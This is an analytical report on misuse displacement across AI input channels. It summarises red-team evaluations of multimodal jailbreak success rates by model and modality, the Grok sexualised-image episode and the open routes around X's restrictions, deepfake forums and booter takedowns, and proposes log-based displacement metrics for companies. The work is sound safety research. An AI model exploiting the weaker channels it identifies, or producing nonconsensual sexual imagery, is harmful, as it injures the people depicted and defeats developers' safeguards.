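Outsiders can't easily tell which of these safeguards a company uses on which channel, but researchers can test how the finished models respond. Twenty-six professional red teamers (people who test systems by attacking them) wrote 363 harmful prompts that combined text with a picture, and a text-only counterpart for each, for an evaluation published in February 2026. The researchers sent all 726 to four commercial models and later to four successors. Annotators who did not know which model had answered gave 82,256 ratings on a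 five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

The first two columns of figures below come from the appendix. The last column adds up the ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse for both kinds of prompt combined.

| Older → newer model | Attack success, text and picture | Attack success, text only | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
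| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

Among the newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni were about equally vulnerable to text-only prompts and prompts with pictures, with gaps of one or two percentage points. Pixtral Large was ten points more vulnerable to text alone.

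However, this only partly tested the image channel. In 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, the picture was harmless and the typed text carried the harmful request. Another 89 put the words inside the picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. One would expect similar rates if most of the harm arrives through the same channel in both versions.

The body of the paper and its appendix give different figures for the older models. The body lists GPT-4o's success rates as 6.7% with pictures and 4.3% with text alone, while the appendix lists 9% and 30%. The appendix is more credible, because the body also states that the GPT models' rate rose by 18 points with pictures and fell by 4 with text, and these changes match only the appendix. The ratings also support the appendix, since 19.2% of GPT-4o's were above "not at all harmful" and the appendix gives an overall success rate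 of 19%. On the body's figures, GPT's text protection would have become about 22 points worse instead of slightly better.

The results also depend on what counts as a success. The appendix rates apparently include answers that annotators found only mildly harmful. By this measure, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o overall (27% against 19%), but a smaller share of its answers were rated moderately harmful or worse. GPT-4o gave a stock refusal in 63% of ratings and GPT-5 in fewer than 1%, so GPT-5 more often tried to give a safe answer than declined to answer. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. If the second group was slightly stricter, that could account for some of the additional ratings of mild harm.

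The GPT study could not show whether misusers switched channels, because the researchers tested both versions with the same 726 prompts. The success rate tripled with pictures and fell a little with text, but this doesn't establish that protection moved from one channel to the other. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which channel the company hardened between the two versions, if either, and the training data, model design and style of refusing may also have changed.

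### The same request through text, pictures, speech and video

Pan and colleagues covered more channels by putting their 972 requests into 24 forms, from plain text to video with noisy speech. They tested these on seven open models and four of Google's Gemini models. Because a model that could not follow speech would otherwise have looked safe, they counted only requests that the model had understood, which they checked by asking it to describe the input.

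For each form, they combined the attack success rate $a$ and the refusal rate $r$ into a safety score:

$$s = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}$$

A model that gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and refuses 50% scores 0.75. The consistency score then depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores:

$$\text{consistency} = e^{-5\sigma}$$

This measure equals 1 if the model is equally safe in every form and falls as the safety scores spread out. The table gives average attack success rates for seven of the eleven models. "One" means text, picture, video or speech alone, "two" means text with one of the others, and "three" means text and speech with a picture or video. The weakest form is the one with the lowest safety score.

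| Model | One | Two | Three | Weakest form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 16.8% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 28.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 50.8% | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 73.3% | 0.45 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 53.2% | 0.42 |
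| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 0.83 |

Protection was very uneven in most of these models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to about 6% of requests that came through one channel, but to 51% of those that combined text with noisy speech. Seven of the eleven models were weakest when requests combined text, speech and a picture or video. VITA-1.5 was among the safest models with a single channel but had the lowest consistency, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.17 in the safety score, compared with 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

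A model can have a high consistency score and still be unsafe. Unified-IO 2 had the highest score because it gave harmful answers to most requests in almost any form. A fraudster would have little reason to switch channels on that model because the first attempt would probably work.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro also seem to contain an error. Its published safety scores for two and three channels are 0.78 and 0.75, but applying the formula to its published rates gives about 0.69 and 0.64. Averaging over forms cannot explain such a large difference. If the rates are right, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly less safe than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both have an overall safety score of 0.78.

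Leaving out requests that the model misunderstood is sensible for judging its safety training, but it overstates how often a misuser would succeed. If a model understands 60% of noisy recordings and gives harmful answers to half of those, only 30% of all attempts succeed. Five language models judged the answers, and people decided the close cases. On a sample of 500 answers, the models' majority verdict on harmfulness agreed with that of three human annotators 89.6% of the time. That is good enough to trust the large gaps in the table but not the small ones.

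Researchers have also studied speech less than pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compiles details of 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, of which 58 involved pictures or video and only nine involved audio. A low success rate for speech attacks may therefore partly reflect how little effort has gone into them.

### What the system cards report

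Developers could settle much of this by publishing results for the same requests on every channel. The Astra card includes a separate set of tests using harmful requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. This comparison helps track image safety from one model to the next, but without typed versions of the same requests, it cannot show whether images are a weaker channel than text. Speech is not a channel to test here, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for software developers, lists only text and images as inputs.

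Anthropic's September card splits its main results on harmful requests and its child safety results by access route, not by modality. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests through the API, the interface that software developers use, when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). On the consumer site claude.ai, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.5%, so the model failed about eleven times as often on the API. In longer conversations that tested child safety, it behaved appropriately 84% of the time on the API and every time on claude.ai.

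Fable refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests on the API and only 0.34% of them on claude.ai. These figures leave out the extra classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, which should narrow the gap in protection and may add some mistaken refusals. Businesses that use the API can also write their own safety instructions. Even so, the same model can be much easier to misuse through one route than another, and a company that compares only channels would miss this.

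## What have misusers done when a route was closed?

No public study seems to have isolated what misusers do when a developer hardens only one input modality. The available evidence concerns access routes and whole websites. One company restricted its image generator on a social network but left it open on its own site. A forum for sexual deepfakes closed, a site that hosted image models removed some of them, and police seized websites that sold cyberattacks. Some studies of these events show only that an alternative was open, while others show that people moved or that total misuse changed.

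### Undressed images on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own website and app, and a public account on the social network X that answers users who mention it. In December 2025 Grok's tools for generating and editing images became available to all users, according to a lawsuit that Rankin describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026). A user could reply publicly to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the account would post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that this used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else.

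On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images. Its estimate was higher partly because it included men and children. It estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children, based on 101 in the sample.

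On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools to paying users (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January). TechSpot reports that the limit blocked free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the X app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app also remained free.

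In mid-January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app or website.

This block is probably the closest public case to hardening an input modality, because editing a photograph requires a picture as input, while generating an image can require only text. X blocked such edits everywhere but, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, blocked generating real people in revealing clothing only where such images are illegal. Elsewhere, a user whose edit failed could still try typing a name or description. That might work for a film star, whose appearance the model may have learned, but probably not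 for a classmate. Nobody seems to have published separate counts of edited and generated images from before and after the block, so it is unknown whether anyone switched.

### The fall on X and the routes left open

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the only measurements of the same thing before and after the restrictions. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%.

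Most of this fall came before or just as X announced its block on editing, so that block is unlikely to be the main cause. AI Forensics suggests that X had already added some safeguards. Limiting access to paying users must have reduced the number of images, but it would have changed the share in minimal attire only if paying users made different requests. Indicator, an online publication, had also expected the bikini requests to decline as the trend faded. It noted that adult content creators were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention, so some of the images in minimal attire were not abusive.

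By a rough calculation, the limit on X could have cut the number of images of people in minimal attire by 96%. Verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of all images before the limit and almost all of them afterwards. If they kept making the same number, every 100 images before the limit would have become about 22, and the number in minimal attire would have fallen from 53 to about two. But some free users may have subscribed to continue, and AI Forensics did not publish the number of images for both periods.

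Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could get around the restrictions on X by going directly to Grok's website or by using Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It also found that Grok Imagine had produced images and videos far more explicit than those on X.

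These findings show that an alternative was open, but not that people moved to it. The website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, and AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* reported on explicit material there on 7 January, two days before the first limit on X. Detecting movement would require comparing the number of abusive requests on the website before and after 9 January, and ideally checking whether they came from people who had lost access on X. The owner of both products may be able to do this, but outsiders cannot.

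Figures on the growth of the Grok app don't show whether misusers moved there from X. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that the app's share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 1.6% to 15.2% between January 2025 and January 2026. Downloads surged at the start of 2026, as news of the undressed images broke. The app was therefore already growing fast, and the publicity may have attracted people who had never used Grok on X.

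Even if people did move to the website, the displacement could be benign or malign, in the terms used earlier. Fewer people might see the images, because an image made there does not automatically appear under the victim's own post, where her friends and colleagues can see it. But the images can be much more explicit, and users can still publish them later.

The alternative routes stayed open for months. After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters tried dozens of prompts, and the results suggest that the core pattern of abuse remained, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger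 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these images may have been made before January, so they do not show how much abuse continued.

One reason for the uneven protection may be legal. AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps, so regulators were pressing only one of the routes. The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people, but the ban is too recent to show how misusers will respond. It took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The company told Rankin that it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police, but banning an account on X would prevent switching only if the ban also applied on the website.

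### Why 53%, 10% and 3% do not form a trend

Fontana and colleagues measured abuse on X after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, 51,477 of which contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

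The studies that reported figures of 53%, 10% and then 3% for abuse on X counted different things, so the figures don't show that abuse fell.

| Study | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Early January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
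| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Conversations where a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | 2.94–3.05% |

The first two rows cover nearly the same days but give 41% and 65%, so definition and method can make a large difference. Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. An image of an invented woman in a swimsuit would count for AI Forensics but not for them. They also had to leave out conversations whose images were no longer available, and X may have removed some of those images because they were abusive. Their data start after the restrictions, so they say they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

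Shares also say nothing about the number of images, and none of the five rows covers the website or the app.

Still, the study gives some evidence about who continued. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one confirmed case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. This pattern could mean that casual misusers gave up and persistent ones carried on, as in the earlier example with 90 casual misusers and ten persistent ones, or that abuse was always this concentrated. Nobody has published the same figures for early January, which would allow a comparison.

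Users may also have changed their requests after X blocked bikinis, which were the typical request in early January. In 54% of the cases users asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny or maid costume, while only 5% specifically asked for swimwear. However, the study counted only requests that succeeded. If Grok refused most bikini requests, bikinis would be rare among the successes even if users asked for them as often as before.

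### A new law and the end of MrDeepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tries to measure whether AI misuse moved elsewhere after two events. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a company it depended on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one because they were so close together.

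They collected weekly data from three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors to those sites. On each forum they compared the sections most likely to contain deepfakes with sections for other kinds of pornography.

For this they used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the two events. Suppose that before April the number of posts in the deepfake section closely followed a mixture of 60% of one ordinary section and 40% of another. The same mixture can then predict the deepfake section after April. In general, the prediction for week $t$ is

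$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

where $Y_{j,t}$ is the activity in ordinary section $j$. The weights $w_j$ are never negative, add up to 1, and make the prediction as close as possible to the actual figures before the event. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted activity afterwards.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis as if the event had happened to each ordinary section instead. They ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after April. The probability of the deepfake section ranking first out of 27 by chance is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

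| Forum and section | Measure | Average weekly difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
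| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Activity rose clearly above the prediction in five of the seven comparisons. Posts in Website B's celebrity section were below the predicted level, though not significantly, contrary to the paper's overview, which says that activity was at or above that level everywhere. That section is also a poor measure of deepfakes, because users choose their own labels and may have started avoiding this one. The 4chan result is less certain than its first place suggests, because with only ten sections to compare, each has a 10% probability of ranking first by chance.

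Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other platforms. They also report "clear net growth", and the data support this claim better than the first.

One reason is that MrDeepfakes was too small to explain most of the increase. It had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 130 a week, while the estimated increase on Website A alone was 737 posts a week. Website A also gained about 2,600 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the event, more than the 1,880 who had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. As in Bogotá, the increase elsewhere is larger than the activity that could have moved, though these comparisons are rough. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in its last year than on average, some people who had only watched may have started posting, and anyone who returned to Website A after two months away counted as newly active. But these effects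 would have to be very large for movement from MrDeepfakes to explain most of the increase.

Deepfakes were also spreading quickly anyway. About 72% of all posts ever made in Website A's deepfake section date from the study period. AI tools became better and easier to use in 2025, which would increase posts in a section for AI images without affecting sections for ordinary pornography. A synthetic control made from ordinary sections cannot account for this. A section for AI images of fictional characters would have been a better comparison, if one had existed on the same sites.

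Another problem is that activity on Website A began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, when MrDeepfakes was still open. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When they repeated the analysis with 16 March as the event date, the increase in prediction error after the event was about eight times as large as in the original analysis. This suggests that something changed on Website A in March that the closure in May cannot explain. The weeks just before the closure were also unusual on 4chan, because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April.

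The study is also a weak test of the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three forums was removing deepfakes. Platforms did not have to comply with the removal requirement until 19 May 2026 (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026, *It Takes a Forum*), after the study had ended. The study therefore tested the threat of prosecution together with the loss of one website, while three large alternatives operated as before.

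Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro show that alternatives were open and that abuse grew on them. Some people from MrDeepfakes probably moved there. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. But the study did not follow individual users or subtract the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so it does not measure the net effect. Its results do make it unlikely that the law and the closure together caused a large fall in deepfakes on these three forums.

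### Where people went for banned models

Medeiros and colleagues found more direct signs that misusers moved elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image models, removed those designed to depict real people. Many were LoRAs, small files that adapt an image model to one person's appearance. The researchers analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads about sexual deepfakes. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, and the researchers describe this rise as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so they cannot compare these mentions with the level before it.

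The comments themselves are better evidence. In July one user wrote that people had been making new celebrity models privately since Civitai's ban, and complained about not being able to find models of two particular women. So the ban had pushed some users elsewhere but also made some models harder to get. Guides in the threads linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities that people could download without Civitai. Some experienced users had moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, and one gave as a reason that American law did not technically cover sharing there. The comments don't show how many people moved.

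People who could not make deepfakes themselves had trouble finding a substitute. Of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, only 62 (0.4%) received one in a reply, although the researchers' automated method may have missed some. The increase that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found on 4chan was also in posts on a request board, so it doesn't measure how many images people received, though requests may have succeeded more often on that board.

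Learning to make the images is harder than asking for them, but some users teach others. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who started posting images after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught others. Such teaching lowers $s_j$, the learning term in the earlier inequality. The researchers could not tell whether these users would have learned without help, and more than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 may not be typical.

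The researchers tracked advertising on Reddit for commercial apps that undress people in photographs. Users often posted links that earned them free credits. In October 2025 the most advertised app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Some users went to other apps. When a user asked what had happened to an undressing service on Telegram, somebody replied with a link to an alternative. But mentions measure only advertising, and existing customers can keep using an app after most of its advertising stops.

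### Websites that sell cyberattacks

The best measurements of net change in misuse come from outside AI, from police action against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill. Researchers can count attacks without knowing which service launched them, for example by running decoy servers that attackers try to use. The total therefore still includes attacks by customers who switch booters.

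On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for a second time, and all 11 came back. Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that lost its address in a December 2018 operation. Its replacement address, which had been registered six months earlier and never used, was among the world's million most visited sites within three days.

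The booters reopened quickly, but most customers did not come back. After the first wave of seizures, the new web addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. The police redirected the seized sites to a page that Vu and colleagues ran, which let the researchers see visitors' IP addresses. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses that visited one seized site also visited another, so at least some customers knew of several booters and looked for a replacement. The real proportion may be higher, since the researchers could not see visits to booters that were still open.

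Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave of takedowns and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. Part of the fall may be seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

Attacks fell at first, so not every customer immediately found another booter, but the total would not have recovered if everyone who lost their booter had stopped for good. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to new, smaller booters. The revived sites had lost most of their visitors, and the two largest survivors kept growing at about the same rate as before, so neither group accounts for most of it. The researchers cannot say whether the new booters served the same customers or new ones, so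 the evidence for a temporary net reduction is stronger than the evidence about which customers moved where.

The police also tried to make the alternatives look risky. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that displayed a warning after people registered, and later made this public. Forum users began telling each other to avoid such sites, and fear of arrest seemed more common than five years earlier. This resembles the hidden car trackers, since customers could no longer be sure which sites were safe, but it did not stop attacks from recovering.

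An earlier campaign had a longer effect without closing anything. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning British users that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. This suggests that some casual customers will stop if warned while looking for a service.

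These results may not apply directly to AI. A seizure happens once, and anyone can then open a new booter cheaply, whereas a company can keep maintaining the safeguard on its image channel. Building a rival to a leading AI model also costs far more than setting up a booter. But misusers of AI don't need a new supplier if another channel of the same assistant still works or they can download a model.

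*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) says it would already be a win if booters went from being casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals. Whether that would reduce total harm depends on how many attacks the committed customers make. After the first wave of takedowns, visits to the affected booters stayed low but the number of attacks recovered, so a developer who counted only the people leaving a closed route could greatly overestimate the benefit of closing it.

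## How can displacement be measured in records of use?

An AI company could look for displacement in its own logs with a method criminologists use to compare counts from before and after an intervention.

### Target, buffer and control

In the policing studies, the target (A) is the place the measure protects, the buffer (B) is where crime would most likely move, and the control (C) is somewhere the measure cannot affect. If a company hardens its image channel, requests with images are the target and the assistant's other channels are the buffer. The company would count harmful completions, meaning answers that give misusers what they asked for.

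In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the counts into the weighted displacement quotient, where 0 stands for before and 1 for after:

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

The denominator is negative if the target improved relative to the control, and the numerator is positive if the buffer got worse. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, Guerette (2009) explains that a quotient above 0 means that benefits spread to the buffer. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain in the target, and one below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain.

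The quotient doesn't tell a company how many harmful completions it prevented. For that, Guerette gives the total net effect:

$$\text{TNE} = \left[A_0\frac{C_1}{C_0} - A_1\right] + \left[B_0\frac{C_1}{C_0} - B_1\right]$$

Each bracket is the count we would expect if the area had followed the control, minus the actual count. Multiplying the top and bottom of the quotient by $-C_1$ gives the second bracket divided by the first, so the quotient is the ratio of the same two numbers that are added to get the total net effect.

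This makes published results easy to check. Guerette's example is a police project in Lancashire, where crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control. The brackets come to 103.7 for the target and 26.8 for the buffer, which add up to about 131 crimes prevented, as Guerette reports. The quotient should be 26.8 divided by 103.7, or 0.26, but Guerette gives 0.411. Either value means that some benefits spread to the buffer.

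### The control decides the answer

Suppose harmful completions through pictures fall from 400 to 100 a week after hardening, while those through all other channels rise from 600 to 700. The table shows the results for two possible changes in a control that started at 1,000.

| | Control stays at 1,000 | Control grows to 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected through pictures | 400 | 480 |
| Prevented through pictures | 300 | 380 |
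| Expected through other channels | 600 | 720 |
| Prevented through other channels | −100 | 20 |
| Quotient | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Total net effect | 200 | 400 |

The same company counts can lead to different estimates of displacement, depending on the control. If the control is stable, misuse that moved to other channels offset a third of the gain from hardening. If the control grew, the estimated benefit is twice as large and no misuse seems to have moved. The displacement estimate changes sign when the control's growth reaches 16.7%, the same as the growth in the other channels.

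The estimate of 200 prevented completions is also subject to chance. If every harmful completion were an independent event, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80 to 320. But one persistent misuser can produce dozens of completions, so real counts vary more. Bowers and colleagues doubled their standard errors because the usual formula probably understates the variation in crime counts. Doing the same here widens the interval to between about 40 additional completions and 440 prevented. A week of data from before hardening and a week from after it are therefore not enough, even with a good control.

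### When not to use the quotient

If the target did not improve relative to the control, the denominator is zero or positive and the quotient cannot be interpreted in the usual way. In *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, a study of seven weeks of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, Ratcliffe and Breen (2011) repeat Bowers and Johnson's warning about this but still calculate the quotient for several such cases.

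Violent crime in the buffer fell by more than half during the patrols, but the quotient was −108.5, which would normally mean overwhelming displacement. The published percentages fit a rise from 13 to 14 crimes in the target, a fall from 26 to 12 in the buffer and a rise from 152 to 162 in the control. With 13 crimes in the target instead of 14 during the patrols, the quotient would have been +18.4.

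For vehicle crime it was 2.3, which looks like strong diffusion, but the target and the buffer had both done much worse than the rest of the city. Ratcliffe and Breen nevertheless describe the first result as displacement and the second as diffusion. The total net effect is more stable. For violent crime, it is about 16 fewer crimes in the two areas together, but the fall occurred only outside the target, so it is doubtful that the patrols caused it.

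### Choosing a buffer and a control

Guerette recommends choosing a buffer, the set of crimes checked for displacement, that is in proportion to the target, unaffected by other measures, and where there is reason to expect displacement. If a town gates its alleys to keep burglars from entering houses at the back, evaluators should check whether more of them come in at the front. Similarly, if an assistant's image channel is hardened, they should check for misuse of its text, speech and video channels. They should count video misuse separately because a misuser can turn a photograph into a short clip. If they combined all the other channels, ordinary variation in text misuse could hide a rise in video misuse.

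Ratcliffe and Breen point out that a buffer need not be next to the target. A company that also sells access to its model through an API could use the API as a second buffer. Leaving out a likely destination is especially misleading if that destination is part of the control. Suppose weekly completions through pictures fall from 400 to 100, and 100 of the 300 lost completions move to the API, which the company has chosen as its control. The control rises from 1,000 to 1,100, and other channels stay at 600. The true net effect is a reduction of 200 completions. But the formula gives 400, and the quotient is +0.18, so displacement into the control looks like diffusion.

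The best control is probably a group of accounts on the same assistant that have not yet received the new safeguard. Misusers could move to almost any product used as a control, including another company's assistant, whose logs are also unavailable.

### A staggered release

The company could give the safeguard to a random half of its accounts first and to the rest some weeks later. Until then, the second half would serve as a control for each channel.

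| Weekly harmful completions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early half, pictures | 200 | 50 |
| Early half, other channels | 300 | 350 |
| Later half, pictures | 200 | 220 |
| Later half, other channels | 300 | 330 |

Without the safeguard, the early half would probably have had 220 completions through pictures and 330 through other channels. The safeguard therefore prevented 170 completions through pictures and added 20 elsewhere, which gives a quotient of −0.12 and a net reduction of 150. Comparing the early half before and after the safeguard would have shown an increase elsewhere of 50 rather than 20.

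Separate controls also help when one channel is growing faster than the others. If a better voice mode makes speech more popular, speech misuse may rise even if nobody has moved from pictures, but it should rise in both halves. In policing, only six of the 44 evaluations that Bowers and colleagues reviewed had a separate control for the buffer.

Misusers in one half can still affect the results in the other. Someone with an account in each half can switch accounts, which raises the count in the control and makes the safeguard look better than it is. The company therefore needs to link accounts that seem to belong to one person, for instance through payment details or devices, and put them in the same half. Misusers in the early half may also tell others that pictures no longer work. If some in the later half then stop trying, the company will underestimate the benefit. Assigning whole countries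 instead of accounts would reduce both problems, but there are so few countries that chance differences between them would affect the results more.

A staggered release also leaves a known weakness open in half the accounts. That may be acceptable if the weakness allows fake product reviews, but not if it allows help with biological weapons. The comparison can also last only as long as the delay, and Guerette warns that displacement may emerge gradually. A four-week comparison will miss misusers who take two months to find another method.

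### Counting attempts as well as completions

Harmful completions are the right measure of harm but a poor measure of movement, because they also depend on how often attempts succeed. Suppose misusers make 1,000 attempts a week through pictures and 1,500 through other channels, and 40% succeed in each case. After the company retrains the shared core, they make 500 attempts through pictures, of which 20% succeed, and 2,000 through other channels, of which 35% succeed. Weekly completions fall from 400 to 100 through pictures and rise from 600 to 700 through other channels. If the control is stable, the quotient (the change in other channels divided by the change in pictures) is −0.33 for completions but −1 for attempts. The other channels gained as many attempts as pictures lost, but total completions still fell from 1,000 to 800, partly because the retraining also protects the other channels.

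A person who is refused may rephrase the same request ten times, which inflates the count of attempts, so the company should also count the accounts that make harmful requests. If it can follow accounts over time, it can check whether speech misuse rose among the same accounts that lost access through pictures, which it cannot learn from totals alone.

Logs must also record which inputs each request contained, since many harmful requests combine a picture with text. The company could assign every request with a picture to the image channel, or to whichever channel carries the harmful content. Most importantly, it should choose a rule before the change and keep to it, because a different way of labelling mixed requests could otherwise look like displacement.

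### One classifier with known error rates

No company can read every conversation, so a classifier has to decide which completions are harmful. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this for images and videos on its platform. They also show how to correct for the classifier's mistakes. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful items, $r$ the share of these that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, the measured share is

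$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

False alarms matter most when misuse is rare. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the flagged items are harmless. The correction can be large even for more common categories. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs* (2026), the correction reduced the estimated share of incidents with evidence of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

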